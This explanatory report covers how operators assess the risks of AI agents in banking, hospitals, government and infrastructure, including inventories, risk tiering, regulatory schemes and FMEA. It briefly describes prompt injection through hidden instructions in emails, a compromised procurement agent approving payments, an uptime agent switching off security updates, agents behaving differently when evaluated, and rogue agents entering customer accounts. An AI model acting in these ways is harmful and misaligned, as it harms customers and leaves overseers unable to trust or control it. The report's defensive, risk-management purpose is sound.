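# Risk assessment of autonomous AI systems in finance, health, government and economic infrastructure

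## What an operator is assessing when an AI agent runs a vital service

Risk assessment means working out what harm a system could do, how often and how badly, both before an organisation relies on the system and for as long as it does. Safety engineers developed most of the methods for aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and banks and hospitals have their own versions. Operators now have to apply them to AI agents. An AI agent, or agentic system, is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools without a person approving each step. The operator is the organisation, such as a bank, hospital or ministry, that runs the agent in a live service, not the company that developed the model. Banks are among the early adopters. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) cites a KPMG survey from June in which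 51% of banks were already piloting agents.

### The parts of an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes the parts of an AI agent. It is joint guidance from six cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and CISA (2026), one of the six, announced it on 1 May. A large language model, a program trained on text, interprets the situation and picks the next action. Tools are connections that let the model query a database, send a message or make a payment. The agent also has outside data sources, a memory that carries information from one step to the next, and a planning workflow that breaks a goal into steps. Its permissions determine what it can do in other systems. The last part is the human check, the points where a person can approve, interrupt or reverse an action.

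At an invented hospital, an AI agent renews 2,000 prescriptions a day. All the hospital's numbers, here and later, are illustrative. When a patient asks for a repeat, the model reads the request, pulls the patient's record, looks up drug interactions in a database and checks its notes from earlier requests. It then either writes a renewal into the pharmacy's queue or refers the patient to a doctor. It has permission to read records and write to the queue, but not to start a new drug or change a dose. A pharmacist reviews its work before the pharmacy dispenses anything, though one pharmacist on an eight-hour shift would have a little over 14 seconds for each renewal. The system counts as an agent because nobody approves the lookups and choices behind each renewal, even though a person sees the result.

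The hospital should read the developer's test results, but they do not cover the hospital's own conditions. A developer tests one model for thousands of customers. It can measure how well the model answers medical questions or resists manipulation, but it cannot know that this hospital's records often omit allergies or that the pharmacist has 14 seconds. The six agencies divide their advice in a similar way. They address adversarial testing, training in simulated environments and capability evaluations mainly to developers and vendors, and they address threat modelling for the particular site, phased introduction and live monitoring to vendors and operators. They also warn that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes of wording and only partly capture real conditions of use. Two hospitals could buy the same model, with identical test scores from the developer, and face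 quite different risks because one gives it read-only access and the other lets it edit patient records.

### Hazard, failure, likelihood, severity

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. In the hospital, one hazard is a renewal in the pharmacy queue for a drug that the patient's kidneys can no longer clear. A failure mode is a specific way a part can go wrong. For example, the record tool might return last year's blood test, and the agent might treat it as current. Several failure modes can produce the same hazard, and a hazard may cause no harm if the pharmacist spots it.

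Likelihood is how often a failure or harm is expected, per task or per unit of time. The unit affects how common a failure seems, since one error per 1,000 renewals means two errors a day at this hospital. Severity is how much harm the failure would cause.

Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. Suppose the agent wrongly renews ten prescriptions a day and the pharmacist stops eight. The inherent risk is ten wrong renewals a day and the residual risk is two. If the pharmacist is tired or rushed and stops only five, the residual risk rises to five, although the agent has not changed. An operator who reports only residual risk is therefore relying on an unstated assumption about how well people review the agent's work.

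Risk combines likelihood with severity. The usual shorthand multiplies them for each failure and adds up the results:

expected loss = (likelihood₁ × severity₁) + (likelihood₂ × severity₂) + …

The sum is useful for budgeting and misleading for safety. Two illustrative failures at the hospital show why.

| Failure | Likelihood | Cost each time | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong renewal gets past the pharmacist and the patient brings it back | 2 a day | $50 | $36,500 |
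| A faulty update disables the interaction check for a day and patients come to harm | 1 chance in 200 each year | $7.3 million | $36,500 |

The two rows have the same expected loss and together average $73,000 a year, but the hospital doesn't pay that amount in any actual year. It pays about $36,500 in 199 years out of 200, and over $7.3 million in the remaining year, when the update failure also injures people. An operator can insure or budget for the small errors, but the update failure could close the service.

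The rare failure, a failed update, is also the one the hospital knows least about. After a year it will have seen about 730 small errors, enough to estimate their rate well, but probably no update failures. A year without an update failure has a probability of 99.5% if the annual chance is 1 in 200, as assumed, and still 95% if the chance is ten times higher, at 1 in 20. An assessor should therefore keep likelihood and severity separate for each failure, and report the chance of a very large loss alongside the average loss.

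### Agents now in service

The degree of autonomy in current use varies, and the human check is where it varies most.

In July 2026, agents at the Swiss bank UBS were producing thousands of alerts a day for financial advisers, for instance when a client's annuity was about to mature. Almazora reports that once an adviser approves a transaction, the agents can execute the trade or transfer the money.

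In economic infrastructure, BNY, a New York bank that moves $2.5 trillion in transactions a day, uses an AI agent to check addresses on cross-border payments. The agent works out, for example, whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, corrects the country code and submits the payment for a person to review. Microsoft, which supplies the bank with cloud services and AI tools and so has a commercial interest in the claim, says a check takes under 30 seconds, down from five or six minutes. The bank deliberately kept the task narrow because a misrouted payment can freeze a very large transfer. By July 2026, BNY's agents had their own logins and human managers.

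Utah has a real counterpart to the invented hospital. The state allows an agent from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, with physicians reviewing its output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes to treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still reviewing the agent's work seven months in. They had agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended, though the sample was small and the reviewers were the company's own physicians. In the next phase, the company will check 10% of cases. That change need not alter the agent or its inherent risk,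 but no one will review most of its errors.

A newer Utah pilot has a faster schedule. Nolla Health's system, launched in September 2026, issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then prescribes by itself for 500 more, and a physician reviews each day's cases afterward. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

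Government is behind the other three sectors, at least in the United Kingdom. The Government Digital Service (2026) counted more than 7,800 users and 15,000 questions in the weeks after the soft launch of GOV.UK Chat, which it reported live in May. But the service only answers questions and leaves the citizen to act, so it is not an agent as defined above. Agents are still at the planning stage. Anthropic is working with the government on an assistant that would guide job seekers through official processes. The UK government has also suggested agents that update the address on a driving licence or register someone with a doctor, which could be rolled out nationally from late 2027.

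In the bank cases and the Doctronic pilot, a person still approves the consequential action. Their good results came from an agent and a reviewer working together, so an operator who plans to remove the reviewer cannot assume the same results.

### What agents change for an assessor

Before it had agents, BNY tried to repair payments with software robots. Staff had to script every step through every screen, and maintaining the scripts took up the time they saved. But an assessor can read a script like that from top to bottom. An agent receives a goal and works out the steps as it goes, so the assessor has no complete list of its actions to read. It may also combine tools in an order nobody foresaw. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, says in an interview in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) that auditors who are used to testing single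 controls, such as whether a payment matches its authorisation, now have to test the whole sequence of actions, including the paths nobody expected.

The same request can also produce different actions on different occasions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners attribute this to randomness in the model, differences in the information available to it, and changes in its surroundings. One successful test is therefore weak evidence that the agent is reliable. If the hospital's agent mishandled a certain kind of request once in 50 attempts (again an illustrative figure), a single trial would miss the fault 98 times out of 100. The assessor has to run each case many times and report how often the agent fails. Even then, the measured failure rate may be too low, since the agencies warn that some agents behave differently under evaluation.

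The system itself also changes, sometimes without any action by the operator. When a hospital rents its model from a developer, the developer's update may alter how the agent reads records. Dimitriadis says a company should reassess its controls whenever it updates the model, connects a new tool, changes the agent's instructions or widens its mandate. He would scale the effort to the risk, because treating every small update as a new system would overwhelm the assessors.

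The faster an agent works, the less time staff have to notice a fault before it affects many cases. If an agent processes 2,000 prescription renewals over an eight-hour day, a fault that staff discover after two hours has already affected 500 of them. A human clerk with the same misunderstanding would have processed far fewer in that time.

Access to other systems increases the damage an agent can do. Each tool lets the agent affect something outside itself, and also gives an attacker a way in, because the attacker can hide instructions in an email or document that the agent will read (prompt injection). Organisations that run no agents are also at risk. In October 2026, five large American banks, including JPMorgan Chase, restricted or blocked outside agents after reports of agents getting into customer accounts without authority. The banks could not reliably tell an agent acting for a customer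 from a rogue one.

### The joint guidance and its advice on low-risk tasks

The six agencies sort the dangers of agents into five categories, and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task needs. In the scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool inherits all of it and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent did the work.
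- Design and configuration risks are weaknesses in how people set the system up. One example is a permission that the system checks once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that act in ways nobody intended, with or without an attacker. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might switch off security updates because they require a reboot.
- Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside suppliers. A small coordination flaw sets agents handing tasks back and forth until the system strains, and agents further along accept invented outputs as true.
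- Accountability risks concern the aftermath. Several agents each play a part in a wrong payment, the logs are in fragments, and nobody can establish which component caused it.

These categories suggest good questions for the hospital, such as whether the agent can write to anything besides the queue, and whether staff could reconstruct, a month later, why it renewed a particular drug. But the agencies' guidance is a security document. Most of its scenarios involve an attacker, and it doesn't estimate how often they occur. Ordinary mistakes, such as trusting an old blood test, are likely to matter a great deal in a clinic, and the guidance covers them much less.

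Its firmest advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". On a plain reading, that excludes prescription renewals, which involve health records and can injure people, and probably money transfers too. Yet the same document recommends human approval for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents were never involved in them. Whether the advice rules out these tasks depends on whether "low-risk" refers to inherent risk, before safeguards, or residual risk, after them. If it means residual risk, the hospital can argue that the pharmacist brings the task within the advice. But the phrase describes the task itself, which favours the stricter reading. Either way, the operator has to assess a task to know whether it is low-risk, and the agencies suggest classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

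The operator first decides which systems need a full examination, usually by sorting them into tiers, and identifies the ways each can fail. It estimates how often each failure will happen and how much harm would follow, then traces how an error could spread through connected software and on to other institutions. It compares the combined estimate with the residual risk its leaders have agreed to accept, known as the risk appetite, and decides whether to deploy. Once the agent is running, the operator revises that judgement as incidents and updates come in.

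## Deciding which systems need a full assessment

A large bank or hospital may run hundreds of AI systems, too many for its staff to examine in depth. It therefore begins with an inventory of every AI system in use. Staff then score each system on a few facts, such as who could be harmed and how much of its output a person checks, and use the score to decide how deeply to assess it. Risk managers call this risk tiering. A system in a low tier may need a short form and an occasional check, while one in a high tier may need independent testing, approval by senior staff, or a rule that a person makes the final decision. Scoring is quick because nobody has to test the system first, but an error in the facts used for scoring can keep a dangerous system from getting a full assessment.

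### Making the list

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published draft guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and final ones in October 2026. According to *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the draft distinguishes three things an institution might list. A model turns data and assumptions into an estimate, decision or recommendation. A system combines one or more models with other components. A use case is the real setting in which someone applies models or systems.

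The choice affects how long the list is and what staff can learn from it. Suppose the example hospital rents one language model and uses it to renew prescriptions, summarise discharge letters and draft replies to job applicants. Its list would have one entry if it listed models and three if it listed use cases. The hospital needs all three entries, because a mistake in a prescription does very different harm from a mistake in a job letter. It should also record that the three uses share a model, so that staff can find every affected use when the developer updates the model.

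Agents make it harder to decide what counts as a separate system in an inventory. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for about 150 financial firms in Asia, told the Monetary Authority of Singapore that it was unclear whether several agents running on one system each needed an entry, and warned that the inventory could become unmanageable. This is a reasonable concern for a bank with thousands of agents. One workable rule is to group agents with the same task and permissions under one entry, and to give an agent its own entry as soon as either differs.

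Each agent's entry in the inventory should name the databases and tools it depends on, whether or not they use AI. Under the MAS draft, tools that follow only predefined rules do not count as AI. If the hospital's drug-interaction check runs on fixed rules, an inventory limited to AI would leave it out, even though its failure could harm patients.

Suppliers add AI to products that an operator already owns. ASIFMA's members complained that outside suppliers often change their AI products without notice, and most wanted the guidelines to cover only AI that a firm buys directly, not AI that its suppliers use in their own work. A bank can't run detailed tests on software that operates entirely inside a supplier's systems, so it is reasonable to expect lighter controls for that software. But a bank that leaves it off the list won't know which services to ask about when the supplier has a failure.

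### Singapore's three dimensions

Under the draft, a financial institution scores each use on at least three dimensions, which Ang and Samynathan (2026), in *Fintech 2026*, define.

- Impact is the potential consequence if the AI fails or someone misuses it.
- Complexity comes from the technology, its novelty or its data.
- Reliance depends on how far people are involved in, or oversee, the process that the AI supports.

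The institution judges inherent risk and residual risk separately. Each institution sets up its own method to suit its business.

The three dimensions fit the hospital's agent well enough, even though the hospital isn't a financial institution. Impact is high because a wrong renewal can injure someone. Complexity is high because the agent picks its own steps. Reliance is harder to score. A pharmacist reviews every renewal, which suggests low reliance, but has only seconds for each one and so probably accepts most of what the agent proposes. An honest assessor would score reliance as high until the hospital had measured how many errors the pharmacist catches.

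A higher score means closer testing, more explanation of how the system reaches its results, and stricter controls on AI from outside suppliers. In the draft, MAS also expects contingency plans for high-risk uses and independent reviews before deployment. According to *Singapore*, a briefing on the draft by another law firm, Bird & Bird, credit decisions, underwriting and financial advice would face stricter standards for explanation, fairness, human oversight and testing. If an institution's total exposure to AI risk is material, MAS may also expect a committee drawn from several departments to oversee it.

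Most of ASIFMA's members objected to complexity as a main dimension. They argued that a simple model can seriously harm clients, while a complicated internal tool may do very little harm. For example, a bank that scored each dimension from 1 to 3 and added the results would give the internal tool more points for complexity, however little harm it could do.

| System | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Total |
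|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model that sets customers' credit limits | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent that files internal meeting notes | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The note-filing agent gets the higher total and the deeper assessment, though the credit model can do far more damage. ASIFMA also complained that the draft classed all AI agents as complex. If every agent gets the same mark for complexity, a bank can't use that mark to decide which of its agents to examine first.

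ASIFMA represents firms that would pay for the extra assessments, but its objection to ranking systems by complexity is sound. An assessor can still use complexity to help judge likelihood, because a system that can combine its tools in many ways is harder to test thoroughly. A bank could set a system's tier by impact and reliance, then use complexity to decide how much testing the system needs within that tier. This is close to ASIFMA's own proposal, which keeps technical characteristics as a secondary factor.

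### What changed in the final guidelines

MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Like the draft, they cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and let institutions fit their controls to their own risks. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations: clear accountability for oversight, risk management across the life cycle, management of third-party AI, and application in proportion to risk.

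The clearest change is the timetable. MAS had proposed a single 12-month transition period, and ASIFMA asked for a longer or phased one. *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that institutions should now meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the earlier date applies to oversight and risk-management systems, and the later one to life-cycle controls and staff capabilities. The draft put the inventory and the scoring among the risk-management systems, so a bank should plan to finish them first. It may then know that an agent is high-risk a year before MAS expects the matching controls to be in place.

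The three dimensions of impact, complexity and reliance are less certain to be in the final expectations. Xinhua's summary doesn't mention them, and the industry objected to complexity, so a bank should check the final text before it builds a scoring system on the draft.

Agents used in wealth management and client engagement could soon face more safety checks before they carry out a task, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (July 2026). Tan says MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance about agents would be useful. Meanwhile, firms can use a toolkit that MAS published in March 2026. A consortium of financial institutions and other partners wrote the toolkit, which covers agents as well as older kinds of AI, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*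 (2026).

### The gap in American bank guidance

US regulators already had a method for deciding which bank models need close attention, but chose not to extend it to agents. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, on 17 April. It replaced guidance from 2011, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

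The method first determines a model's materiality from its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's decisions, which the bank can often measure, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. A model that helps meet a legal requirement or manage financial risk usually counts as riskier than one that does neither. More material models warrant more rigorous oversight. The bank may only need to record an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

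Complexity plays a different role here than in Singapore's draft. The regulators count it towards a model's inherent risk, along with its assumptions and data quality, but not towards materiality. (They use "inherent risk" more narrowly than this report does, to mean weaknesses in the model itself.) A bank using this method wouldn't rank the note-filing agent above the credit model merely because the agent is complicated.

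A footnote, however, excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, banks should use their own risk management to decide what controls such systems need. Agents are therefore still subject to oversight, but the regulators give banks no specific method for assessing them. The guidance is non-binding even for the models it covers. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor management of model risk.

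The line is hard to apply when an agent uses an older model. Suppose a bank has a statistical model that estimates the chance of a borrower defaulting. The guidance covers that model, but not an agent the bank later adds to read the estimate, request more documents and approve small loans. Yet the agent changes the model's exposure, because the model's estimates now lead to loans without a loan officer's involvement. The bank should reassess the model for that reason alone, and the guidance supports this by recommending that banks consider further analysis when they extend a model beyond its original use.

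The regulators also said they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request collects evidence and opinions from the public but imposes no controls. Until the regulators turn the answers into guidance, each bank must choose its own method for agents.

One candidate is the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury released in February 2026. It adapts a general framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and contains 230 control objectives, which are results an institution's controls should achieve. An institution answers a questionnaire about its use of AI, and the answers place it at one of four stages of adoption: initial, minimal, evolving or embedded. More objectives apply at later stages, and all 230 apply at the embedded stage.

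This spares a small bank with one chatbot from working through a list meant for a bank that uses AI everywhere. But the stage describes the whole institution. A bank at an early stage could still have a single agent with authority to move money, so the bank also needs a score for each system.

### A worked score from Canada

Before a Canadian federal department uses an automated system to make or support an administrative decision about someone, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire in which each answer carries points. Some questions concern risk, including the kind of decision, the people it affects, the data and how easily the department could reverse the effects, and their points make up the raw impact score. Others concern mitigation, such as consultation, data quality and privacy safeguards, and produce a separate mitigation score.

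The two scores combine as follows:

final score = raw score, if the department earns less than 80% of the available mitigation points

final score = 0.85 × raw score, if it earns 80% or more

The final score, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines the level.

| Final score | Level |
|---|---|
| 0–25% | I, little or no impact |
| 26–50% | II, moderate impact |
| 51–75% | III, high impact |
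| 76–100% | IV, very high impact |

A hypothetical department uses a system to decide disability benefit claims. The point totals here are illustrative. Officials give the system 112 of 200 risk points, or 56%, which would place it at Level III. They also give it 41 of 50 mitigation points, or 82%. Because this is above the 80% threshold, they multiply the 112 risk points by 0.85 to get 95.2, or 47.6%, which places the system at Level II.

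The drop has large consequences because a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, while the system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II. If the department had earned 39 mitigation points instead of 41, it would have scored 78% for mitigation and received no deduction, and an official would still have to decide every claim.

The formula is easy to check, and two officials who give the same answers get the same level. But it adds all mitigation points together, whatever they are for. A department could earn the deduction largely through consultation and good privacy practice, neither of which helps an official notice a wrongly refused claim. Departments with raw scores a little above 50% or 75% have a strong reason to find a few more mitigation points. A reviewer should examine those cases most closely and ask which safeguard justifies removing the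 person from the decision.

### The American test for government

The US government uses a single threshold, which the Office of Management and Budget set for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. An agency using such a system must test it before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor it in use, train its operators, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place. After that, they were to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet the requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

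The term "principal basis" is hard to apply. Suppose an agent collects a claimant's records and recommends a refusal, and an official signs it. The recommendation may be one input among several if the official reads the file and often disagrees, but if the official signs 99% of recommendations within seconds, the agent's output is the principal basis in practice, regardless of the written procedure. An agency can find out by measuring how long officials spend on each case and how often they overrule the agent. A high rate of agreement is ambiguous, because the agent may be right most of the time. The agency can resolve this by inserting some cases with known errors and counting how many the officials catch.

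### Health software and infrastructure

In health care, the first question, before any scoring, is whether the software is legally a medical device. In the United States and the European Union, that depends mainly on what the maker intends the software to do. Software intended to diagnose or treat a patient is generally a device, while software that only books appointments or sends bills is not. The maker of a device has to meet safety requirements before selling it, and the hospital can ask for the resulting evidence.

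US law excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions from its definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals. It must also give recommendations to a health professional and let that professional independently review the basis for them, rather than rely primarily on the recommendations. The invented hospital would struggle to meet the last condition because its pharmacist can open the patient's record but has no time to read the blood tests, check the interactions and form a separate view. An agent that sent renewals straight to patients would more clearly fail to qualify, because it would not be advising a professional.

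The EU's AI Act adds its own category of high-risk systems, and a system can fall into it in two ways. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law requires an outside body to assess that product. Many medical devices qualify this way. The second covers AI used for purposes the Act lists as sensitive, which include judging a person's creditworthiness, deciding eligibility for essential public benefits, sorting emergency calls, and serving as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent that controls pressure in a water network could therefore be high-risk, while one that drafts the water company's invoices would not qualify on that ground.

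A system on the list can fall outside the category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people. An operator that relies on the exception should keep monitoring what the system does, since an agent that starts by sorting documents may later recommend decisions about the people in them.

High-risk status creates duties for operators as well as developers. Operators must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. Public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using a listed system. Firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same. The assessment covers who will be affected, how they could be harmed, and what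 the operator will do if that happens. Safety components in critical infrastructure are exempt, so a water company could run a high-risk agent without this assessment.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied the high-risk rules to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 at the latest for regulated products. An operator that relies on the 2024 text alone may therefore have the wrong deadlines.

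American infrastructure operators have less guidance. In April 2026, NIST published a concept note for a critical-infrastructure profile, a version of its AI risk framework adapted to services such as power and water. The note sets out what the profile should cover and invites comment, but it doesn't give a power company a method for sorting its agents into tiers.

### Scoring an agent by its powers

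Most of these schemes start from the decision an AI system affects. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, also starts from what the agent can do. It applies to agents in any sector. Its first pillar is to assess and limit risks in advance. Ang and Samynathan describe this as choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's autonomy and access to tools and data. The other pillars cover human accountability, technical controls and the responsibilities of users.

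The framework separates factors that affect impact from those that affect likelihood. The impact factors include how much error the field can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. The likelihood factors include the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task. An operator can assess most of these factors from the agent's settings, before there is any record of failures, and use them to compare agents. Finding an agent's failure rate still requires testing, because an agent with a complex task may be reliable.

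A score based on these factors can quickly become outdated. Suppose the hospital scores its agent at approval, then over the next year lets the agent adjust doses and cuts the pharmacist's review to one renewal in ten.

| Factor | At approval | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | Reads patient records | Reads patient records |
| Scope of action | Repeats an existing prescription | Can also change the dose |
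| Reversibility | Pharmacist can delete any renewal before dispensing | Pharmacist sees one in ten before dispensing |
| Autonomy | A person reviews every result | A person reviews a tenth of results |
| Task complexity | Confirms that the same drug is still suitable | Chooses a dose from test results |

Four of the five answers have changed, though the model may be the same. If the inventory lists only "prescription renewal, vendor model, reviewed by pharmacist", nobody reading it would know about the changes. Each change might have looked small to the person who approved it. The pharmacy manager who cut the reviews may not have known that the agent could now alter doses, and the IT team that gave it that ability may have assumed that a pharmacist still checked everything.

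### Systems that outgrow their tier

This problem is worst in the lowest tier, which staff review least often. Suppose the hospital has 30 low-tier systems, and each year three of them gain a permission that should move them up. If staff review these systems every three years, they take 18 months on average to notice a change. At any time, about 4.5 systems (3 × 1.5) would have too shallow an assessment. Annual reviews would reduce that to about 1.5 but triple the number of reviews. This illustrative calculation assumes that changes are spread evenly over time.

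The inventory entry for a low-risk system can be brief as long as it states what the agent can read, what it can change and who reviews its work. ASIFMA suggested recording all the details only for higher-risk uses and a minimal set for the rest, which would save a good deal of work. But if the minimal set leaves out permissions, the operator has no record to compare with the agent's current access and can't tell whether the system still belongs in its tier.

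The regulators address change in general terms. MAS's draft calls for controls on changes to AI already in use, and SR 26-2 advises banks to watch for conditions that would make an immaterial model material. Dimitriadis more specifically advises reassessing an agent when it gains a tool or a wider mandate. All of these measures depend on someone telling the risk team about the change.

An operator can reduce that dependence by linking the inventory to the software that grants permissions. The hospital's approved entry would let the agent read records and add renewals to the queue. If an administrator tried to let it change doses, the software would block the new permission until an assessor had scored the agent again. Similarly, if the hospital cut the pharmacist's reviews, the queue could hold every unreviewed renewal until someone approved the new review rate.

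Such a link detects changes in formal permissions but not changes in how people use the agent. If a pharmacist stops reading the records, the hospital relies more on the agent even though no setting has changed. Systems can also create a risk together that none has alone. For instance, one low-tier agent might copy patient records into a shared folder, and another might send emails using that folder's contents. MAS's draft and SR 26-2 both call for assessing aggregate risk for this kind of reason. The hospital would therefore need to score each agent in its inventory and also check which agents share data, tools or a model.

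## Identifying the ways an agent can fail

Once an operator has decided that an agent needs a full assessment, its staff have to work out how the agent could fail. They can start quickly with a checklist of failures seen in other agents, but they need an analysis to find failures particular to their own service. Safety engineers have two main methods for this, though neither measures how often an agent fails. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a process step by step and scores the ways each step could go wrong. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a team starts from the harms it wants to prevent and works back to the actions that could cause them, even when every part works as intended.

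### Checklists of known failures

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has an Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework for organisations that run too many agents to analyse each one from scratch. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, explain how it works. An assessor first describes the agent under three headings:

- Components are the model, its instructions, its tools and its memory.
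- Design covers the connections between agents, what each agent may access, and how well staff can trace what it did.
- Capabilities are the actions the system can take by itself, such as running code, editing files, making payments or searching the internet.

The framework lists capabilities instead of particular tools because several search tools may do the same job, while one connection to a code repository may allow many different actions.

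The assessor then considers three failure modes for each item: the agent performs badly, an attacker manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. Finally, the assessor links each failure to a hazard, which in this framework means the resulting harm, such as a data breach or an injured user, and not the dangerous state that comes before it. At the invented hospital, one risk is that the agent, which can edit data, writes the wrong drug into the pharmacy queue and harms a user. Another is that the drug interaction database malfunctions and returns nothing, the agent treats the blank as "no interactions", and a user is harmed.

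Some combinations make no sense, so Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks supported by research or real cases. Their draft register has more than 50 risks, including errors that spread from one agent to another, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) covers in more depth. A hospital that is among the first to let an agent renew prescriptions will find few real cases, so it should also keep plausible risks that nobody has yet documented.

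The assessor scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and drops those below the organisation's thresholds. In a worked example, an invented research agent that searches the web starts with 38 risks from the register. With thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 risks remain, and the register lists 17 controls for them. The team must apply some controls and should adopt or adapt others, while the rest are advisable for high-risk systems. In a second example, an invented coding agent has more capabilities and the company using it sets stricter thresholds, and 25 of 48 risks remain.

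Keeping a risk only when both its likelihood and impact scores meet their thresholds is dangerous in a vital service. Under the research agent's thresholds, a catastrophic risk with a likelihood of 3 would drop out. So would the faulty update that disables the hospital's interaction check, because it is rare. The hospital could avoid this by keeping every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely. Khoo and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework has not been evaluated empirically, so it is unclear whether teams that use it catch more failures.

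Staff can also borrow from checklists of human error. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) suggests an agent equivalent for each of twelve well-known causes of human mistakes. The equivalent of fatigue is a task with more information than the model can process, which may lead it to lose track of earlier safety instructions. This could happen to the hospital's agent when it handles a patient with 20 years of records. The paper proposes the comparison without testing it, but it gives clinicians who know nothing about language models a familiar place to start.

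### Scoring each step with FMEA

The US military was using FMEA by the early 1960s, and it is now common in radiotherapy. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, found 62 published analyses, three quarters of which used it. The team draws a map of the process, lists the failure modes at each step and scores every one on three scales, usually from 1 to 10. The scales are severity, occurrence (FMEA's term for likelihood) and detectability. A high detectability score is bad, because it means the failure would be hard to catch in time. The product is the risk priority number:

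risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability

Two illustrative failures at the hospital show the weakness of this formula.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update disables the interaction check, and the agent renews a fatal combination of drugs | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| The agent sends a renewal to the wrong pharmacy branch, and the patient has to wait | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |

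Multiplying a failure's severity and frequency scores can give a frequent delay the same priority as a rare death. The scores only rank failures on each scale, so a severity of 10 doesn't mean a harm 3.3 times as bad as a severity of 3.

Many radiotherapy teams have worked around this. Among 26 studies that set a fixed cut-off for the product, the most common was 100, which would leave both of the hospital's failures without a remedy. But 11 of the 26 also had a separate cut-off for severity. The most common severity cut-off was anything above 7, which would require the hospital to address the fatal combination. Hindmarsh and colleagues also warn against comparing the numbers between sites, because teams define the scales differently and have different checks. A hospital can therefore reuse another hospital's list of failure modes, but it has to do the scoring itself.

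For an AI system, the list has to include failures that an older process map would lack. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) gives examples from data, models, tools and organisations, such as a change in the documents that a system retrieves, a tool that times out, or staff who don't know where to report a problem. For each failure, the team records the cause, a signal that would reveal it and a control. If the interaction database changed its drug codes, for instance, the signal might be that the agent suddenly finds fewer interactions, and the control might be to hold all renewals until someone has checked.

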